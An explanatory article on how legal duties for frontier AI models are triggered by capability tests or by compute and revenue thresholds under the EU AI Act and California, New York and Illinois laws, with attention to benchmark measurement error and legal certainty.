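# Legal certainty and measurement error in AI duties triggered by capability tests

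## How a test score can create a legal duty

A capability trigger is a legal rule that attaches a duty to an artificial intelligence (AI) model because of what the model can do. Other rules rely on a simpler measure, usually the amount of computation used in training. Capability is harder to establish because it has to be tested, and test results, like breathalyser readings, contain some error. When a result is close to the legal limit, that error can decide whether a company owes the duty. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have still written capability into their rules because they want to control the ability to do harm, and better algorithms can produce the same ability with less computation.

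### Models, agents and pass rates

An AI model is a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted, by training on text, code, images or other data, until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. A language model on its own only produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in software called a scaffold, which passes the model's text to tools such as a web browser or a command line, returns the results, keeps notes between steps and supplies standing instructions. The model and scaffold together form an agent, which can carry out multi-step tasks such as finding and fixing a fault in a program. The same model can be used in many different scaffolds, and a good scaffold often lets it finish tasks that it fails in a poor one.

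A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring them. It might hold 100 exercises, each requiring an agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and recover a hidden string of characters. The pass rate is the share of tasks solved, so it depends on what counts as solving a task. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each task on any one attempt, and that the attempts are independent. With one attempt per task, its expected pass rate is 30%. If the tester counts a task as solved when any of five attempts succeeds, the expected pass rate is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are valid, but a legal rule for models with "a pass rate above 50%" would apply to this model only under the five-attempt convention.

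A legal threshold turns a continuous quantity into a yes or no. A driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.079% is hardly more sober than one at 0.081%, but in most US states only the higher reading is an offence in itself. An AI model's capability can trigger legal duties in three ways. A statute can define a class of models by their capability, an authority can designate a particular model, or a statute can hold a company to a threshold that the company wrote for itself.

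### Classification under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties for model developers on those that provide a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" (a systemic-risk model). *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidation by the law firm Osborne Clarke, sets out the Act as it now stands. Under Article 51(1)(a), a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities evaluated on the basis of appropriate technical tools and ...", including indicators and benchmarks. A model can qualify without an official finding, so the provider, which is the company that develops the model and puts it on the market, has to work out for itself whether the model qualifies and notify the European Commission if it does.

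Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ...". This definition compares a model with other models and includes no score or named test. The threshold therefore rises whenever a stronger model appears, and a provider could in principle move above or below it without changing its own product. It is unclear how many models count as "the most advanced", and whether "recorded" refers to published results or to any result that somebody holds. Both sides of the comparison are test results, so both can contain errors.

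Article 51(2) supplies the number that Article 3(64) lacks, but it is a measure of computation, which the Act treats as evidence of capability. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A provider whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations can tell that the presumption applies without running any benchmarks, though it can argue for an exception under Article 52. Falling below the threshold does not create the opposite presumption. A model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, still belongs to the class if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models, and only testing can settle whether they do.

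The Commission can make the capability test more definite. Article 51(3) directs it to adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators when technical advances make this necessary. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The Commission could therefore add a named benchmark with a fixed pass mark to EU law without a new statute.

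The Digital Omnibus on AI, the first set of amendments to the Act, did not take that step. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Its most consequential change was to postpone the separate duties on high-risk AI systems. It did not change Article 51, whose older wording at ai-act-law.eu matches the amended text.

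### Designation by the Commission

Article 51(1)(b) lets the Commission bring a model into the class by decision, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. It must find that the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to those in Article 51(1)(a). Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria that the Commission has to take into account:

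- the number of parameters in the model;
- the quality or size of its data set;
- the computation used in training, or a stand-in such as cost, time or energy;
- its types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Annex presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users;
- the number of registered end-users.

Only the entry on benchmarks and evaluations deals directly with measured ability. It covers the model's autonomy, its capacity to learn new tasks and "the tools it has access to". The last phrase is awkward because tools usually belong to the scaffold rather than the model.

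The Annex gives the criteria no weights and sets no minimum score. An unreliable benchmark result matters less than it would under a strict pass mark, because the Commission can consider six other kinds of evidence alongside it. But a provider can know every fact about its own model and still be unable to predict the decision. Under US Executive Order 14409, officials also decide which models are "covered frontier models", using classified tests of cyber capability.

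### What a provider of a systemic-risk model owes

Classification adds four duties under Article 55. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour; assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level; track serious incidents and report them without undue delay; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. The Act exempts providers of freely licensed open models from some documentation duties, but they lose these exemptions if the model is classified.

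Oddly, the test that decides whether a model is in the class has to meet a looser standard than the evaluations that follow. Article 51 requires only "appropriate" tools for that test, while Article 55 requires providers whose models are already in the class to evaluate them under "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to investigate and fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that acted intentionally or negligently up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

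### A company's own threshold in California

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, followed Governor Gavin Newsom's 2024 veto of a more demanding bill. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which the statute defines by computation and revenue. Capability becomes relevant afterwards, through a document that each of these companies must write.

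Section 22757.12, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses thresholds for judging whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and how it applies mitigations based on the results. The full statute, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without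 meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

The legislature left the capability threshold to each company and made it enforceable by requiring large frontier developers to "comply with" their own frameworks. A developer that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their risk management and gives public bodies the means to check it. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws built on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

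The risk of liability gives companies a reason to keep their thresholds vague. The attorney general has an exact standard to enforce if a company writes "70% on this benchmark", but much less to enforce if it leaves the decision to its experts' overall judgement. A company can also change its threshold. It must publish a material change and a justification within 30 days, but nothing in the text of section 22757.12 prevents it from making the change after it has seen a score.

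In November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. According to *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026), the suit alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. A court could decide that allegation without comparing a test score with a threshold.

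### Which triggers rest on capability

| Rule in force | What brings the duty into play | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(a) | Capabilities level with the most advanced models | Measured capability, with no fixed score |
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Computation, as presumed proof of capability |
| AI Act, Article 51(1)(b) | A Commission decision under Annex XIII | Capability, computation, reach and other factors |
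| SB 53, coverage | Training computation and company revenue | Computation and revenue |
| SB 53, duty to follow the framework | The company's own threshold | Capability, as the company defines it |

So far, few binding duties depend on a test score alone. The EU defines the legal category by capability, but the only number in Article 51 is a computation threshold, and a provider well above it can treat its model's classification as settled. Scores matter more in three situations: when a strong model needed comparatively little computation, when the Commission is considering a designation, and when a Californian developer has put a figure into its framework. The first situation should become more common as training becomes more efficient.

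### Legal certainty, fair notice and due process

Legal certainty is a general principle of EU law that requires rules to be clear and precise, and their effects foreseeable, so that the people they bind can know their obligations and act accordingly. Courts apply it most strictly where a rule can lead to a penalty. The European Parliament and Council relied on the same idea in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) when they rewrote the definition of "safety component", a term that helps to decide which AI systems are high-risk. According to its recitals, the old wording lacked the clarity that providers needed to determine whether their systems qualified. The same complaint could be made about "high-impact capabilities", a term the Omnibus did not change.

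The nearest American counterpart to legal certainty is fair notice, which US courts derive from the due process clauses of the Constitution. A law must give people a reasonable opportunity to know what it requires before the government can punish them for breaking it. Courts tolerate more vagueness in business regulation than in criminal law.

Due process also covers how an authority reaches a decision against someone. Its core requirements are notice of the case, a real chance to answer it and an impartial decision-maker. EU law has equivalent guarantees. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must share its preliminary findings and give the provider a chance to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

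### Monday and Tuesday

Suppose a Californian developer's framework commits the company not to release a model without extra safeguards if it solves at least half of a set of 100 hacking tasks. The company runs the test on Monday, and the model solves 52. On Tuesday it repeats the test with the same model, scaffold and tasks, and the model solves 48. Language models commonly pick each word by a weighted random draw, so an agent can take a slightly different first step on Tuesday and be trying a completely different approach forty steps later.

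If Monday's run counts, the company must apply the safeguards, and a release without them exposes it to the penalty; if Tuesday's counts, it has no such duty. The average of the two is exactly 50, which satisfies "at least half" with no margin. SB 53 contains no rule for choosing between the runs. It protects statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to follow the framework. The company could run the test again on Wednesday. If it may stop whenever it likes, it can stop after a score below half, and an authority with the same freedom can keep testing until a score reaches half.

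## The case for triggers that can be counted in advance

Variation in scores between repeated tests causes no trouble if the duty depends on something a developer can calculate beforehand. Several legal and policy writers therefore want the law to start from inputs: the computation used in training, the money a company spends on research, or the size of the company. They accept that these figures reveal less about danger than a good test would. But a developer can work out whether the duty applies before training begins, the answer does not depend on a tester's skill, and neither side can easily dispute it afterwards.

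### Computation as a first filter

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, start from scaling laws, the finding that prediction errors fall fairly regularly as developers use more computation together with more data and larger models. Practical abilities also tend to improve. Computation costs little to calculate, and the company that supplies the chips can confirm the total without learning the developer's secrets. A developer that stays under a threshold by training less will usually end up with a weaker model, so such evasion partly serves the rule's purpose.

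A developer can also estimate a training run's total compute before the run begins, because it has to reserve chips well ahead. A capability test requires a model to test, and a test of the finished model comes too late to trigger a duty to guard the model against theft during training.

Heim and Koessler would use computation to pick out models for notification and closer examination, and let capability tests help determine which safeguards each model needs. They agree that capability is the better guide to risk, but they object to using it at the first stage, where the law needs a quantity that people can measure easily and early.

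The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, makes the legal version of this argument in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*. A company that cannot tell whether a rule covers it may spend heavily on duties it does not have, or break the rule by accident and be punished. The uncertainty also harms the public by causing litigation and weakening compliance.

The same paper describes how California's legislature dealt with the problem in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The May 2024 version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. To catch more efficient models, it also covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on commonly used benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. After critics objected that the bill would stifle innovation, the State Assembly replaced the benchmark clause with a further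 requirement that training cost more than $100 million, to exclude cheaper models.

### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would move the trigger from the model to the company. Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They compare AI developers with banks and insurers, which US law regulates largely as firms because their products change quickly. By their count, only five to ten American companies work at the frontier, and legislators can follow those companies' spending more easily than the design of their models. With a company-based trigger, nobody has to decide when an updated model becomes a new one. Some dangers, such as sabotage by an employee or the theft of an algorithm, do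 not depend on a model's properties.

Another strong argument against capability triggers is that they give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, since finding one immediately brings new duties. A spending threshold removes that reason, which matters because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about these models.

A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and regulators already have ways to treat connected companies as one, including banking law's tests of common control. They add that so few firms are involved that a sham would be obvious.

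Their trigger requires judgment as well as arithmetic. Spending counts only if it goes towards general models with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition", so an accountant would have to decide which projects have that aim. That decision could matter a great deal for a company that spends $1.1 billion a year, a third of it on narrower systems, though it hardly matters for one that spends $20 billion.

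### Coverage rules in three states

California, New York and Illinois have all chosen countable triggers, and the figures are now identical.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 29 September 2025 | 19 December 2025; amendments 27 March 2026 | 6 July 2026 |
| In effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Frontier model | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
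| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year | Same | Same |

Under California's law, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts to train a frontier model. The computing total used to classify a model includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, which is further training on narrower material. Every frontier developer must publish basic information about its models and report serious incidents, but only large ones must have a safety framework. The revenue test for being large includes the revenue of the company's affiliates.

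New York reached this position in two steps. In the first version of its law, published by the New York State Senate, a frontier model needed both 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The definition also covered models distilled from a frontier model, meaning trained on its outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments adopted California's definitions and dropped the distillation clause. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the dates of both signatures.

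The amending bill from the New York State Senate (2026) uses a countable trigger for its filing duty. A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, and it risks a penalty of $1,000 for each day it fails to file. A state office publishes the list of companies that have filed. That list would be hard to maintain if inclusion depended on the latest test score.

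Illinois followed in July 2026 and became the first state to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027. The framework and yearly audit requirements start a year later.

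California's procedure for changing its triggers also favours countable ones. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions. Section 22757.14, as reproduced by AGORA, requires it to favour definitions that a company can apply before training, that are simple, and that outsiders can verify. A benchmark score would do poorly on the first criterion and not much better on the others. An earlier draft let the attorney general adjust the definition by regulation, but amendments removed this power, according to the California State Assembly analysis. Only the legislature can now change the threshold, which is slower but gives companies more warning.

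The developer whose model scored 52 on Monday and 48 on Tuesday was a large frontier developer on both days. The score still determines whether its framework's extra safeguards apply, so a trigger that can be counted in advance establishes who has to test but not how to interpret the result.

### How precisely a developer can count

A computation total is itself an estimate, and there is no agreed standard for making it. The most detailed official method is in guidelines that the European Commission (2025) published on 18 July 2025 to help providers apply the AI Act's presumption at 10²⁵ operations. A provider can work from the hardware:

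C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the total number of operations, N the number of chips, L the time in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip and U the share of that speed which the chips achieve on average. Or it can work from the model, using an approximation that holds for many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data.

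Suppose a provider plans to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The second formula gives 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. The provider expects to use 10,000 chips for 27 days, each with a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieve 40% of that speed, the first formula gives 9.2 × 10²⁴. At 45% it gives 1.04 × 10²⁵, and the presumption applies.

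The guidelines allow for this kind of uncertainty by letting a provider use any method whose result is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the figure it reports. An estimate of 9 × 10²⁴ is therefore acceptable even if the true total is as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵. Any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ could be on the wrong side of the threshold and still be within the permitted error. The provider must nonetheless report the number to two significant figures, which is more precision than a 30% margin supports.

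When it is doubtful whether a model will reach the threshold, the provider's duties depend on its estimate of the computation it will use. A provider whose estimate reaches the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, normally before the main training run starts. A provider whose estimate falls short need not notify, but it must keep monitoring its use of computation in case the total rises.

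So the counted trigger also has a grey zone, but a more manageable one. Heim and Koessler put growth in training computation at about fourfold a year, and at that rate the leading developers would pass through the zone in a little over five months. A developer can reduce its error by keeping better records, or plan a run that stays well clear of the threshold. An auditor with the same records and counting rules should arrive at much the same total. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that companies may instead keep models just below the threshold, and that regulators may respond with intrusive audits of how those companies train.

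Deciding what to include in the total is harder than the arithmetic. The Commission's general rule includes all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training material produced by other models), even for samples the provider later discards. The provider can leave out safety tests, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the computation used to train a parent model from which it distils the new one.

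Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run that gives a model its general abilities. They argue that the evidence for scaling laws concerns pre-training, that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1%, and that other companies often do the fine-tuning. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite industry observers who put all later training at 10 to 20% of the total, and rising. If later training makes up 15% of the total in the example above, that total is 1.06 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would be above the threshold on the Commission's count but below it on Heim and Koessler's.

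For legal certainty, the Commission's choice of a single count matters more than whether it chose the better one. The three state definitions include later training but do not provide an estimation method or error margin, or mention synthetic data. Ball and Ramakrishnan list further questions, such as whether to count a stretch of training twice when a run fails and restarts, and how to treat a model that keeps learning after release. Legislators could answer all of these, but states might answer them differently, so a model could be covered in one state and not in another.

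### Where computation and ability part

The more serious objection is that a developer may count computation correctly and still learn little about what its model can do. In 2024 Sara Hooker, then at the AI company Cohere, questioned computation as a measure of risk and warned that thresholds based on it could soon become obsolete, partly because algorithms improve. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, also from the Institute for Law & AI, cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training computation every nine months. If that continued for three years, performance that once took 10²⁶ operations would take a sixteenth as many, or about 6 × 10²⁴, which is below even the EU threshold.

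A training total also leaves out the computation that a model uses while it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering and tends to do better the longer it works. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the much smaller o1-mini could beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, yet SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. Heim and Koessler themselves report that improvements made after pre-training can match the effect of a 5- to 20-fold increase in training computation.

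They reply that Hooker misunderstands the threshold's purpose. It is a filter, which need only be roughly right if a closer look follows. When it catches a harmless model, the developer loses some time and money on notification and testing, and regulators can then lift any precautions that prove unnecessary. This works well for large models that turn out to be safe, but small models that turn out to be dangerous fall below the threshold and never get the closer look. The EU has a second route for such models, through measured capability or designation. The states have no second route, and the amendments to SB 53 expressly removed foundation models below the computation threshold.

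Regulators can update the threshold, but doing so takes away some of the predictability that justified it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that the EU threshold dated from 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it in the coming months. Experts and national governments had urged a change, but the Commission had not committed to one. Whether to raise or lower a threshold is also debatable. Heim and Koessler note that more efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, while the burden on smaller companies, or evidence that the models it covers pose little risk, is a reason to raise it.

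Revenue is an even rougher guide. A start-up with $5 billion from investors and $200 million in sales could train the most capable model in the world and not have to produce a safety framework in any of the three states. Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test would probably catch that company, but it would miss a cheap model with one dangerous skill. They admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. California's legislature made a similar admission in SB 53, finding that models from smaller companies may one day pose catastrophic risks and that further legislation may then be necessary. Supporters of countable triggers thus accept error about which companies are dangerous in exchange for certainty about which are covered, and that error grows as capable models become cheaper to train.

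## The case for measuring capability under fixed rules

If the law aims to control what models can do, the most direct approach is to test them and attach duties to the results. Supporters of capability triggers accept that a test gives a less certain answer than a count of inputs, as long as an authority fixes the tests, procedure and threshold in advance so that anyone who follows the procedure can find out whether a duty applies.

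In Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, EU legislators justified the class of systemic-risk models on the ground that "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". But the Act does not provide a method for measuring those capabilities.

### What a computation threshold catches and misses

In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a 2026 article for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, Maldonado argues that computation thresholds are both too broad and too narrow. When the Biden administration chose 10²⁶ operations in 2023, no model on the market had used that much. Grok 3 was the first, in February 2025, and the research group Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will be well behind the leaders by then, but their developers will still have to comply. A developer can also derive a small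 model from a large one, by distillation or by pruning (cutting out parts of the network that contribute little), and keep much of its ability at a fraction of the cost, so two equally capable models can come under different rules.

Maldonado wants Congress to direct the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation to write and regularly update a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risk. The article does not discuss measurement error or how to treat a model close to the threshold.

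Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, argue that capability should be the main trigger for extra safety measures. Computation predicts capability imperfectly, and capability predicts risk imperfectly. A capability threshold removes the first source of error. A threshold for risk itself would remove both, but they judge current estimates of AI risk too unreliable for that. They agree with Heim and Koessler that regulators should start with computation as an initial filter.

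### From acceptable risk to a test score

A legislator who writes "50% on this benchmark" has to explain why the figure is not 40% or 60%. Koessler and colleagues would derive the figure from a limit on risk. The regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable, as a combination of likelihood and severity. Other industries already set such limits. In US aviation, for example, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. The regulator or company then needs a risk model, which maps the ways a capability could lead to harm. Experts use this model to estimate the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless the developer adds safeguards.

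As a hypothetical example, suppose a regulator will accept an increase of at most 1 in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and expects two groups a year to attempt one. The regulator can then allow a model to raise each group's chance of success by about 1 in 20,000. The capability threshold is the lowest test score at which experts think a model would give that much help. If the regulator expects twenty groups instead, the permitted increase per group falls to about 1 in 200,000, and the threshold must be lower too.

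Nobody knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten, which is why Koessler and colleagues say that risk estimates should inform capability thresholds without determining them. To allow for uncertainty, they propose a "margin of safety", with stricter limits for more serious and irreversible harms. This resembles what measurement specialists call a guard band. It reduces the number of dangerous models that the duty misses but catches more harmless ones. They propose the margin for risk limits and do not suggest how large it would need to be for a variable test score.

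### A single score for EU law

*A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) is the most concrete official proposal. It is an external study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, and does not represent the Commission's position. The proposal turns the Act's comparison with "the most advanced" models into one number that a provider can calculate.

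They would have the regulator choose widely accepted public tests that cover different general skills. A test should cost no more than roughly $1,000 to run and take one skilled person no more than three days. It drops out once the three best models are within one percentage point of the maximum, and some of the proposed tests were already close to that in 2025. The suggested basket is:

- MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions with ten options each;
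- GPQA-diamond, questions that can take a human expert more than 30 minutes;
- MATH level 5, the hardest problems in a mathematics collection;
- HumanEval, a set of programming exercises;
- 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests coding agents;
- a reduced version of MLE-bench, which tests agents on machine-learning engineering.

The worked example uses only the first four tests, on 33 models. Models that do well on one of these tests tend to do well on the others, so a single number can hold much of the information in all four. Principal components analysis, a standard statistical method, finds that number by choosing the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. Here the best combination accounts for 69% of the variation, and the authors interpret it as general capability. The other 31% includes differences in the kind of skill,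 such as being strong at programming and weak at science, which a single score largely discards.

The provider does not have to repeat the analysis. It enters its four results as fractions in a weighted sum:

Score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

The weights differ mainly because scores vary more on some tests than on others. Once the weights are adjusted for this, each test contributes about a quarter. The authors also offer a simpler version that is close to a plain average.

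The threshold is the score of a reference model that the regulator considers borderline. The paper uses OpenAI's GPT-4o purely as an example, which gives a threshold of 0.99. An invented model with results of 72%, 44%, 50% and 88% would score 1.87 + 1.44 + 1.15 + 1.74 − 5.25 = 0.95, so it would not have high-impact capabilities. If the provider repeated the test and the model got 46% instead of 44% on GPQA-diamond, its score would rise to 1.02 and it would have high-impact capabilities.

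To save money, a provider could stop testing if a model scored below 65% on MMLU-Pro. The next screen is 40% on GPQA-diamond and 45% on MATH, though the wording leaves unclear whether a model has to score below both thresholds or only one. The authors describe all these percentages as illustrative.

Because providers may run the tests themselves, the regulator would publish an official test protocol that sets the exact versions, setup, number of runs and scoring rules that count for legal purposes. The proposed protocol requires one run of MMLU-Pro and the average of three runs for each of the other three tests. An expert group could oversee the choice of benchmarks. The regulator would review the benchmarks, threshold and protocol every six months.

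### Results near the threshold

A few of the study's results show how the method treats real models.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH level 5 | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 71.4% | 44.9% | 60.3% | 82.3% | 1.108 |
| GPT-4o (reference) | 73.5% | 43.9% | 47.6% | 90.2% | 0.993 |
| Mistral Large | 69.7% | 41.9% | 55.6% | 86.6% | 0.942 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 73.2% | 35.9% | 45.2% | 82.9% | 0.523 |
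| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.9% | 7.1% | 26.5% | 22.6% | −2.658 |

The ranking supports the case against relying on inputs. Qwen2.5, with 72 billion parameters, is above the threshold, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, is well below it. Training Llama 3.1 would take more than five times as much computation as training Qwen2.5 on the same amount of data.

Mistral Large misses the threshold by 0.05. Four more correct answers on the 198 questions of GPQA-diamond would have put it above. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose no margin around the threshold and no rule for results this close. Rounding can also change the outcome. GPT-4o defines the threshold, but with the weights as printed it scores 0.98 and falls short.

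To test how well the method withstands noise, the authors added random errors with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points to the test results and compared the new ranking with the old one. By their measure of agreement, only nine of the 528 pairs of models changed places, and they concluded that the method is robust enough for practical purposes. But a model can keep its rank and still cross the threshold. If the errors on the four tests are independent, the error in the combined score has a standard deviation of 0.13, more than twice Mistral Large's distance from the threshold. The authors consider errors of that size unusually large, but even with errors a third as large, Mistral Large would score above the threshold more than one time in ten.

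DeepSeek-R1 had a different problem. It came third from last because it kept running out of its text allowance before giving an answer, which the authors acknowledge was a fault in the setup. Under the tiered procedure, its 49.9% on MMLU-Pro would have ended the assessment at the first step. A fixed protocol makes results reproducible, but if the setup is faulty, others will reproduce the same error. Under the study's proposal, the regulator's result would prevail if the regulator got substantially better performance "with the same methods", but here the methods themselves were at fault.

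The study also states that it does not consider whether its method is suitable for classifying systemic-risk models under Article 51.

### Adding tests for dangerous behaviour

A model's general ability is weak evidence of the particular dangers it poses. A model can be mediocre at mathematics and still give useful help with a cyberattack. Vanschoren, who co-wrote the study, addressed this gap in a companion report for the same centre. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (2025) proposes a double trigger that combines general capability with safety benchmarks, which test for harmful behaviour directly.

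Every general-purpose model would first take the cheap capability tests, along with quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. A model that scores below the minimum and shows no warning signs would normally be exempt from further testing. All other models, and any model meant for a sensitive field such as medical diagnosis, would go on to more expensive tests of specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. This keeps costs down, but it can miss the models that justify a second trigger. For example, a small model with one dangerous biological skill could score below the minimum, show no warning signs, and never take the biology test.

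It is also unclear how the two results combine. Vanschoren writes of classification based on "a combination" of capability and harmful tendencies, but argues elsewhere that safety tests can identify dangerous models that are not especially capable. The effect of measurement error depends on whether the law requires both results or only one. Suppose each test is wrong 10% of the time and the errors are independent. If either result is enough to trigger the duty, a model that should trigger neither test has a 19% chance of being covered by mistake, and one that should trigger both has a 1% chance of being missed. If the law requires both results, those chances are 1% and 19%.

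The report sets no thresholds and has no rule for borderline results. It leaves the minimum capability score and the warning signs to an expert group. Vanschoren acknowledges that safety benchmarks are immature and cover only some of the dangers, and therefore also recommends human testers and monitoring after release.

### A threshold that rivals can move

Hobbhahn and colleagues make the Act's comparison with rival models more manageable by turning it into a number that stays fixed for six months at a time. During that period, a provider with a finished model can work out its status, unless its result is very close to the threshold. A provider planning a release in a year cannot do this, because the regulator may have reset the threshold twice by then, using models that do not yet exist.

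For finished models, the uncertainty mostly favours the provider. As the threshold rises, a model below it will probably stay below, and one above it may no longer qualify. A new set of benchmarks could still push an old model over the threshold by giving more weight to its strengths. The choice of reference model matters even more. Nine of the 33 models qualify when the reference is GPT-4o, but only two do when it is o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

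Relative thresholds are also weak on safety, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is no less able to do so when a stronger rival appears. One could reply that the weaker model adds little danger if the stronger one is already available. Koessler and colleagues favour counting only the added risk where AI worsens an existing danger, but they find it unclear whether the baseline should include competitors' systems. The weaker model could also still add danger if the stronger one has better safeguards. Maldonado wants a definition that follows dangerous capabilities and keeps the category small, but these aims will conflict if hundreds of models acquire the same dangerous skill.

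An absolute threshold does not depend on rivals. The risk-based method produces one by setting the threshold according to how much harm a capability could cause. Another option is to compare models with people. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) does this for the separate question of whether a model is general-purpose. Human performance changes far more slowly than AI performance, so a provider could plan around such a scale for years. The paper does not choose a threshold, however, and shows that different choices lead to different classifications. An absolute threshold would also cover more models over time, and Maldonado makes the same complaint about computation thresholds.

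### What experts preferred

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford, 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked experts which types of threshold they wanted. In September and October 2024 they invited 379 people, most from the OECD's network of AI experts. Of those invited, 166 took part and 116 finished. Participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

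Average support was 1.13 for capability thresholds and 1.07 for risk thresholds, but only 0.28 for thresholds based on training computation. Participants gave more support (0.68) to using computation to select systems for closer examination, and they agreed that computation alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable (1.20). In the consultation, 26 people likewise said that computation thresholds should be used alongside other types.

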